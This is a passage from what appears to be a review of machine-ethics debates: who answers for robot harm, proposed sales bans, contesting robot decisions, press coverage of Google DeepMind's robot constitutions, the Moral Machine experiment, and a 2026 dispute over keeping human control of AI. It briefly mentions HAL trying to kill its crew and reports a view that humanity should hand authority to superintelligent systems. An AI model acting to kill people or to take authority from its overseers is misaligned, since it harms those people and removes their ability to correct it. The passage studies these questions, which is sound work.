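Formosa and Ryan think that laws and conventions can settle much of the question of who is responsible when a robot causes harm. A dog's owner can be responsible for a bite without controlling the dog's every movement. Similarly, a law could make the manufacturer or owner of a driverless car fully liable, or require everyone who uses such cars to pay a tax or buy insurance that covers the risk to others. Insurance would compensate a victim's family but might leave what Danaher calls a "retribution gap", because the family may want to see a particular person punished. Formosa and Ryan admit that they haven't fully resolved the problem.

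The two sides may be closer on responsibility than they appear. In Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say they are glad their machines can't be morally responsible, because they want the blame to go to the machines' designers and builders. Fossa believes Johnson, Bryson and Tonkens object only to treating machines as full, responsible moral agents. On his reading, they could accept a machine that takes moral considerations into account but is still a tool.

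Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, make a different argument for a similar view of responsibility. For Aristotle, an action is voluntary if it originates in the agent and the agent knows what he is doing. Sison and Redín argue that a machine can't act voluntarily, because people give it its goal and its instructions, and it chooses only the means. They also use Aristotle's distinction between making something and acting. We can judge a chair without asking why the carpenter made it, but whether a gift is generous depends on the giver's reasons, and giving well helps to make someone a generous person. On this view, a machine can't become good through the good results it produces.

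They apply this to a man who climbs into the back seat of a self-driving car on a busy motorway. He doesn't want the car to crash, but he is responsible if it does, because he chose to stop paying attention against the maker's recommendation.

Their account gives a clear reason to blame people rather than machines, but less guidance on how the machine should behave. Someone who fully accepts it could still want the feeding robot to stop when the woman refuses food. An engineer would then have to program the robot to recognise a refusal and give it enough weight.

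### Banning sales

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend a moratorium on selling robots that "claim" to have ethical reasoning skills. This would protect the public from the technology while allowing academics to continue studying the issues.

Winfield called this question premature in 2019, because the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. If artificial moral agents ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first, and then stricter regulation than for other robots. His point about timing is weaker now that Google DeepMind has released robot planners that follow written safety instructions, though not for safety-critical work.

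These products also show a problem with the proposed ban. If it covers only robots whose makers claim they can reason about ethics, a company could avoid it by selling the same robot as "safe". A rule against misleading advertising would deal with false claims more directly. To protect people from bad decisions, the ban would have to apply to what a robot does, whatever its maker calls it.

A ban would also have drawbacks. Poulsen and the Andersons both mention the shortage of carers, and an elderly person who wants to stay at home may have nobody to help. The Andersons warn that machines will act on their own without ethical constraints unless people insist on adding them. A moratorium could make this worse if it kept ethical programs off the market but allowed autonomous robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would presumably answer that robots should then do only jobs for which ordinary safety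 features are enough.

### Challenging a robot's decision

Aijaz, in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, starts from the assumption that such systems exist and asks how people could challenge them. Aijaz proposes five grounds:

| Ground | What a person could object to |
|---|---|
| Ethical | The decision had bad consequences, violated a duty or broke an ethical principle |
| Epistemological | The system's information was false, missing or biased |
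| Explainable | The system can't explain its decision |
| Empirical | The system had the right information but still produced the wrong result |
| Evaluative | People can't give feedback, intervene or override the system |

The challenger also considers the product's stage of development and how far the effects reach, from one individual to the whole world. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a moral module mistakes an escaped pet turtle for a pest and hurts it. The owner could object on ethical and epistemological grounds, and on explainable grounds if the robot can't explain why it did so. In a much more serious example, a military drone attacks a civilian because it mistakes a selfie stick for a weapon.

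The grounds are useful as a checklist because they separate a robot that had the wrong facts from one that had the right facts and still chose badly. But the challengers score the urgency of their own complaints, so two people could rate the turtle's injury very differently. Aijaz also acknowledges that people usually challenge a product only after its release, that there may be no time for a challenge in hospitals or on battlefields, and that a problem is easier to contest once it affects a whole community. The legal route for a complaint is often unclear too.

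Aijaz considers the evaluative ground the most important and wants human decisions to take precedence over the machine's. A driverless car in an emergency can't meet this requirement, because no passenger can override it in half a second. Anyone who insists on it has to keep the car out of such emergencies, which probably means keeping it off ordinary roads.

### Who puts the robot there?

The two sides disagree most about whether robots should be given moral decisions at all. They agree that a toaster doesn't need moral reasoning and that Corti is a sensible use of AI. Formosa and Ryan even accept that people may want to keep a human in charge of weapons. Their case for AMAs depends mainly on situations in which no person can decide in time.

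Sison and Redín reply that these situations arise only if people choose to put robots in them. Having landmines doesn't oblige governments to use them or to invent better ones. Similarly, legislators could prohibit robotic triage nurses or require a human to stay in control of every car. A human may be slower than a machine but can take responsibility for the decision, and Sison and Redín don't see what we would gain by giving that up.

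Formosa and Ryan think driverless cars are at least one case in which we would gain a great deal, because they could save thousands of lives a year. If so, refusing to use them would also lead to deaths. Requiring a human to supervise might not help much. Ben Byford, in Poulsen and colleagues, cites research suggesting that expecting people in a self-driving car to stay alert may be too optimistic.

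Some places have already given robots moral decisions. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although Sison and Redín wrote in 2021 that commercial pressure for driverless cars was fading. That doesn't settle what a hospital should do. If a nurse is on duty, the hospital has little reason to let a robot decide who gets the last dose of a medicine. If nobody is on duty, Formosa and Ryan would want the robot to weigh the patients' needs as well as it can, while Sison and Redín could fairly ask why the hospital had left the ward without a nurse.

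## How have the press and the public treated robot morality?

Most people probably learn about moral robots from fiction, news stories and the occasional magazine essay, where Asimov's Three Laws and the runaway trolley come up constantly. A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews warned that a prominent early framework can strongly influence later work, citing the Three Laws, which Asimov designed to generate stories rather than moral decisions. If the Three Laws and the trolley take up most of the attention, the public may never hear Wallach's case that a robot needs many mental processes working together.

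### Two philosophers write for the public

In 2009 the magazine *Philosophy Now* published a special issue on machine ethics. In his editorial, *The Conscience Of The Machine*, Wallach asks whether machines can make moral decisions, whether humanity wants them to, and whose morality they should follow. The contributors cover emotions, Moor's four levels, Kant, and the Andersons' programs, so the whole issue gives a fair picture of the field at the time.

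Wallach's own article opens with the trolley problem, which he uses to show that most people's intuitions don't follow a simple count of lives. He later argues that moral reasoning depends on emotions, social knowledge and unconscious processes. He spends a paragraph on Asimov to warn that rules can fail, for example when two people give a robot conflicting orders. Here, both familiar examples lead the reader towards the comprehensive model. Wallach also quotes Daniel Dennett's complaint that in philosophers' thought experiments "the sun always shines, the batteries never go dead".

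The article is weaker on how a comprehensive model would work. Wallach says engineers will have to combine rules, learning and faculties beyond reasoning, but he doesn't mention LIDA or work through a decision, so a reader could agree with him and still not know what to build.

Two years later, Colin Allen reached a much bigger audience with *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), a New York Times essay about what engineers could achieve within five to ten years. The newspaper published it on Christmas Day and it drew 129 comments, according to *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), a post on the blog he shared with Wallach.

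Allen dismisses Asimov's laws as "Great fiction, but unworkable theory" and doesn't use the trolley problem. His main example in *The Future of Moral Machines* is a car that detects that it has been parked outside a bar and asks its driver to prove that he is sober. An ordinary breathalyser lock would treat all drunk drivers alike, but Allen wants a car that can distinguish a man who only needs to get home from one who has had a couple of drinks with dinner and has a four-year-old in the back seat who needs urgent medical care. The car could estimate the risk of an accident from traffic conditions and insurance statistics. The driver could then override the lock, and a device like an aircraft's black box would record that he had taken responsibility.

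This example introduces the subject better than the trolley problem does, because the situation is ordinary and the solution divides the work between a person and a machine. Allen admits that the car's estimate doesn't settle how to weigh one danger against the other. But he says almost nothing about the comprehensive model. He suggests that moral agents may use ethical theory as outfielders might use physics, which they don't need to catch a ball but could study afterwards to improve. He doesn't explain how a machine would make moral decisions in the first place.

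### What the readers added

In a discussion of Allen's essay hosted by the National Humanities Center, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected to the idea that a moral machine must follow principles. Dancy thinks that what is appropriate in one situation may be wrong in a very slightly different one, and that no rules determine when this happens. Juries, for example, decide whether someone was negligent without a general test for negligence. In his view, a machine therefore needs to pick the response a wise person would pick, whether or not it has principles. It needn't feel a wise person's regret about the options it gave up.

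Allen replied that their views were closer than Dancy supposed, and quoted two sentences that had been cut from the newspaper essay during editing. In them he suggested that ethical theories mainly identify the dimensions on which people can evaluate an action afterwards, such as overall well-being or respect for others, and needn't be the agent's reasons for acting at the time. The published essay therefore left out a large part of Allen's hybrid approach.

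Dancy also speculated that neural networks might learn from cases as children do, and that engineers could then copy the resulting skill from one machine to another, which is impossible with people. Companies now routinely copy trained networks this way. If a network has learned good judgement, copying it can give every robot that judgement, along with the network's mistakes.

A commenter who had run an engineering department for over thirty years thought the discussion was naive. He wrote that in companies, lawyers and public-relations consultants would decide how robots behaved, based only on legal liability and sales. He exaggerated, since the Bristol and Tufts engineers clearly thought about ethics, but those engineers weren't selling anything. Neither Allen nor Wallach said much in their articles about who inside a company would make these choices.

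Allen ended his essay with the difficulty of getting engineers and philosophers to work together. In his view, engineers would wait a long time for philosophers to supply a usable theory, but philosophers would probably dislike what engineers built without them. The problem remained in 2022, when the Carnegie Council's *Any progress in building moral machines with Colin Allen* introduced a conversation between Allen, Wallach and Anja Kaspersen with much the same complaints about both groups.

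### The Economist's three proposals

In June 2012 The Economist ran an editorial, *Morals and the machine*, that began with HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001*, which tries to kill the crew because its instructions conflict. The writer then asked whether a drone should fire on a house where a target is hiding among civilians, whether a driverless car should swerve away from pedestrians if that endangers its passengers, and whether a rescue robot should tell people the truth if this might cause a panic. The writer judged Asimov's laws of little use in the real world, partly because a battlefield robot would have to break the first one.

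The magazine called for progress in three areas. First, laws should determine whether the designer, programmer, manufacturer or operator is at fault when a robot does harm, and robots should log the reasons for their decisions. Second, the judgements built into robots should seem right to most people. Third, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers should work together more closely.

These proposals were sensible, and the emphasis on liability filled a gap that Wallach and Allen had left. But the writer treated robot morality as choosing the right verdicts and said nothing about what a robot needs in order to notice a dilemma. The writer also suggested that the need for logs might rule out neural networks. Robot makers have since adopted neural networks anyway, and logging their decisions is still a problem because a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

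The comprehensive model got some attention online. A member of the forum LessWrong posted the abstract of the LIDA paper by Wallach and colleagues and predicted that it would interest many readers. One of the two commenters searched for other academic papers on "Friendly AI" and quoted a proposal for shaping the culture in which powerful AI would emerge. The other discussed search terms and thought that "machine ethics" was winning. Neither mentioned attention, feelings or the timer that ends a LIDA agent's deliberation.

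The abstract may have been partly responsible. In it, Wallach and colleagues promise to demonstrate how an agent can use its general decision-making mechanisms to make moral decisions in many domains, but they don't mention that they had built only parts of the agent. Someone who read only the abstract could have mistaken a design for a working machine.

### Google's robot constitutions in the news

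Google DeepMind's announcements are a good test of reporting on robot morality because anyone can compare them with the news stories. *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) introduced AutoRT, a system for collecting training data. Over seven months, it directed 52 robots, up to 20 at a time, through 77,000 trials in office buildings. AutoRT's constitution was a set of prompts "in part inspired by" Asimov's laws. The company wrote that prompting alone couldn't guarantee safety, so the robots also stopped if the force on their joints became too high, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight.

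Gizmodo's *Google Wrote a ‘Robot Constitution’ So Its Machines Won’t Kill You… Hopefully* presented the constitution as rules that would govern Google's "upcoming army of intelligent machines". The article mentions the force limit and the off switch but omits that AutoRT was for gathering data, and it describes the rules as "based on" Asimov's laws. The Verge's report, which appears in Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'*, described AutoRT's purpose correctly.

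Griffin's (2024) story for The Independent, *Google reveals new ‘robot constitution’*, is the most careful of these, despite a headline about robots accidentally killing humans. He explains that a robot might hurt a homeowner by tidying too vigorously, and he includes Google's warning that nobody could rely entirely on the models to be safe.

The stories that stressed Asimov could have said more about how Google had changed his laws. According to designboom's *google’s robot constitution lays down rules*, Google's second rule required a robot to protect itself and its third required it to obey people. Asimov put obedience before self-protection. The Tufts robot that refused to walk off an edge used the same order as Google. Designboom helpfully lists the rules, but its headline calls the robots humanoids, while Google's photograph shows an arm on wheels.

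The following year, *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) announced two AI models for robots, a method for generating constitutions, and a dataset called ASIMOV for measuring safety. The Independent's *Google DeepMind launches robot AI* made a more serious mistake. It reported that the new models came with a "moral compass" and that "the ASIMOV model" was the most complex set of rules ever used in working robots. It attributed this claim to Google DeepMind, but Parada's announcement contains nothing like it. ASIMOV is a collection of test questions, and Sermanet and colleagues state on their project page that the constitutions are not intended for deployment. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils new AI models for robotic control* described the dataset and the constitutions correctly in two sentences.

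The mistake matters because testing a robot doesn't make it safe. Someone who believes that a robot has a moral compass may trust it near a child without asking how it did on the researchers' test.

The coverage of Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 was better. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* calls naming a safety benchmark after Asimov "on the nose", then correctly explains what the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests. The article also gives success rates for physical tasks, such as 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 44% for tying a rubbish bag. It gives no rate for the safety benchmark, and Parada gave none in the announcement, so readers can't tell how often the robot would refuse to do something dangerous.

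### Have Asimov and the trolley crowded out the rest?

The table shows what some of these pieces discuss, together with Yale Scientific's student profile of Wallach.

| Piece | Asimov's laws | Choosing whom to harm | Many faculties working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallach, 2009 | Yes | Trolley and footbridge | Yes, the main argument |
| Allen, 2011 | Yes, briefly | No | No |
| The Economist, 2012 | Yes | Drone and driverless car | No |
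| Yale Scientific | Yes | Driverless car | Briefly |
| LessWrong post | Only in a comment | No | Yes, in the abstract |
| Gizmodo and Griffin, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| The Independent, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| The Next Web, 2026 | In the benchmark's name | No | No |

Nearly every piece in this selection mentions Asimov. The comprehensive model appears only where Wallach wrote the piece, gave the interview or co-wrote the abstract. The selection is small and unsystematic, but it suggests that the model never found many advocates in the press.

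Press attention to Asimov did not necessarily displace coverage of comprehensive models. Google brought up Asimov's laws and named its benchmarks after him, so reporters who mentioned him were covering what the company had announced. They were also writing about robots that follow written rules, and had no particular reason to bring up LIDA. Supporters of comprehensive models had no finished moral agent to show, which seems enough to explain the lack of news about one.

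*Raising good robots* (Rini, 2017) compares teaching morality to a robot with bringing up a child. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson began a Scientific American article by supposing that science-fiction fans might think Asimov had already settled which principles to use, and treated his laws as a starting point for discussion.

The larger problem with the Asimov frame may be that it leads readers to ask whether the rules are good, when the harder question is whether a robot can tell that a rule applies. Readers of Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* (2026) argued about the first question. One recalled saying that all robots needed the Three Laws and being told that the stories were about how the laws fail. Another replied that in Asimov's universe the laws worked well for thousands of years and let humanity settle other planets. A third pointed out that everything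 would depend on the definition of "human". It's a good discussion of Asimov, but nobody asked whether a robot could tell that a rule applied, for example by noticing a person standing behind it.

Fiction is also a poor guide to how robots are likely to behave. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) generated questions from moments in science fiction when a robot or AI had to make a decision. The fictional machines' decisions matched people's preferences only 21.2% of the time, while a language model's judgements matched them 79.4% of the time. The low figure mostly reflects writers' need for a plot in which something goes wrong. The stories were still useful as a source of rules, and the model's agreement with people rose to 95.8% when it judged the answers against rules derived from science fiction.

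### Forty million choices about a driverless car

The trolley problem has influenced research into public opinion much more than it has influenced the news stories. The Economist had suggested that a robot's judgements should seem right to most people, and in 2016 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched a website that collected people's moral judgements on a very large scale. Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

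Each visitor saw 13 pairs of pictures. In each pair, a driverless car with failed brakes could either stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in, for example, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were human, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

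To measure each preference, they compared how often visitors spared characters with a feature and how often they spared characters with the opposite feature, averaging over everything else:

ΔP = P(spared, with the feature) − P(spared, with the opposite)

Visitors had to let either the young or the old characters die, and they spared the young about three-quarters of the time (ΔP = 0.49). The other two strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

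Countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster that included many Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in one that included much of Latin America. Awad and colleagues also noted that the results conflicted with a 2017 ruling by the German government's ethics commission that cars must not distinguish between people by age or sex. This conflict matters less because the website did not measure what people want from cars.

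The Moral Machine website may not have captured what the public thinks. Its visitors chose to take part, and most were young, male and college-educated, though the sample was large enough to compare countries. The main criticism, which Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray made in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), is that the website forced people to favour somebody. Visitors couldn't say that a self-driving car should ignore a person's age or status. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat the two groups equally, most people chose it.

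This is a strong objection. A person forced to choose between saving a doctor and a homeless man may pick the doctor and still be horrified by a car that looks for doctors. The 40 million decisions show which features people use to break a tie when they have to, but they are much weaker evidence that people want a machine to use those features.

The set-up also leaves out everything Wallach thought was difficult. The car has already detected a dilemma, has data on everyone's age and occupation, and can predict exactly who will die. A real car would have to estimate all of this in a fraction of a second. Even if an engineer adopted every preference in the data, the car could still fail to detect the pedestrians.

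### Blaming a robot for doing nothing

Researchers have also studied how people judge a robot after it has chosen. Malle, Scheutz, Arnold and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, told people about a runaway train carrying four miners in a coal mine. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and all four will die. Someone at a switch can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one miner who is working in ear protection. The one at the switch was a repairman for some participants and a repair robot for others.

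People expected the robot more strongly than the man to divert the train, and blamed it more if it didn't. In a follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues confirmed that people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, and the reverse for a human. But this held only when a picture showed a mechanical-looking robot. When the robot looked humanoid, people judged it much as they judged a person.

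These results cast doubt on the common assumption that the safest thing for a robot to do is nothing. If a maker programs a rescue robot to stand still whenever it is unsure, the public may blame it for deaths it could have prevented. The results also mean that a company can change the standard people apply to a robot by giving the same program a different body. This seems to be something designers should know about people, but not a reason to build different morals into different bodies, since it would be odd if the right choice in the mine depended on whether the robot had a face.

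### Not wanting the machine to decide

People can expect a robot to act in an emergency and still wish that a person had been in charge. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of driving, legal, medical and military decisions. Participants generally preferred a human to make these decisions, even when they learned that the machine's decision had turned out well.

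Bigman and Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. This is close to Véliz's argument about moral zombies, and it suggests that many people without training in philosophy share her intuition. Bigman and Gray also tried to make machines more acceptable by limiting them to giving advice, making them seem more capable of feeling, or making them seem more expert. Some of these approaches showed promise, but the aversion was hard to remove.

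Making a machine seem more capable of feeling is a worrying remedy, because a manufacturer could do it without improving the machine's decisions. Giving the machine an advisory role is more honest. That role also suits Corti, the emergency-call system, but it doesn't help when nobody has time to consider the advice.

More recent work suggests that people can dislike a machine's role and still approve of its reasoning. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to compare moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When they were later told that one of each pair came from a computer, they identified it more often than chance, possibly because it was better. Allen,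 Varner and Zinser had foreseen that a machine might fail their test by giving better answers than a person would.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that readers rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than that of The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so a newer one would probably do at least as well.

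Labelling moral advice as human or AI seems to make a large difference to how people receive it. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four experiments with about 2,600 people, who knew whether the advice came from a human or an AI. Participants trusted the AI less. They also expected it to favour the greater good, and they distrusted both human and AI advisers that did so. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice on one case expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human.

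This complicates the coal-mine results. People seem to expect machines to sacrifice one person for several, and may blame a robot that doesn't, but they are wary of taking advice from anyone who reasons that way. A designer seeking public approval would have trouble satisfying both attitudes with a single rule. These studies all used written cases, and none of the participants had lived with a robot. People's attitudes could shift in either direction after a year with a robot that reminds them to take their pills.

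### The argument of November 2026

In late November 2026 a related question became front-page business news. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Critics told Axios this would be a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said publicly that people should keep control.

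Most of this dispute is about who should run society, which has little to do with care robots. But the supporters' main example, the driverless car, does bear on machine ethics. They argue that once statistics show such cars to be safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Formosa and Ryan defend moral machines on similar grounds. Mills also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects people to keep many decisions for themselves, even some that an AI would make better. Bigman and Gray's participants likewise preferred to leave decisions to people, even when the machines' decisions had turned out well.

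Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said the report blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political positioning while building much the same products.

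The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but both involve moral choices. Driving is a task, and a fully self-driving car will sometimes have to put one person at risk to protect another. A legislature could decide in advance how cars should treat such cases, which would fit Amodei's insistence that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". But the law would have to leave many decisions to the car, for the reasons Dancy gave about juries and negligence.

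The polls that journalists cited at the time didn't measure public opinion on robot morality. Castro mentions a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, and a November survey from the University of Southern California that found broad support for more oversight of AI. A person could hold both opinions and still be happy to ride in a driverless taxi.

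On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on a core principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, presented this as urgent. Whether a robot could comply depends on what counts as control. A driverless car could comply if control means that people set the rules, can inspect the results and can take the car out of service, but not if it means that a person must be able to override every decision in time.
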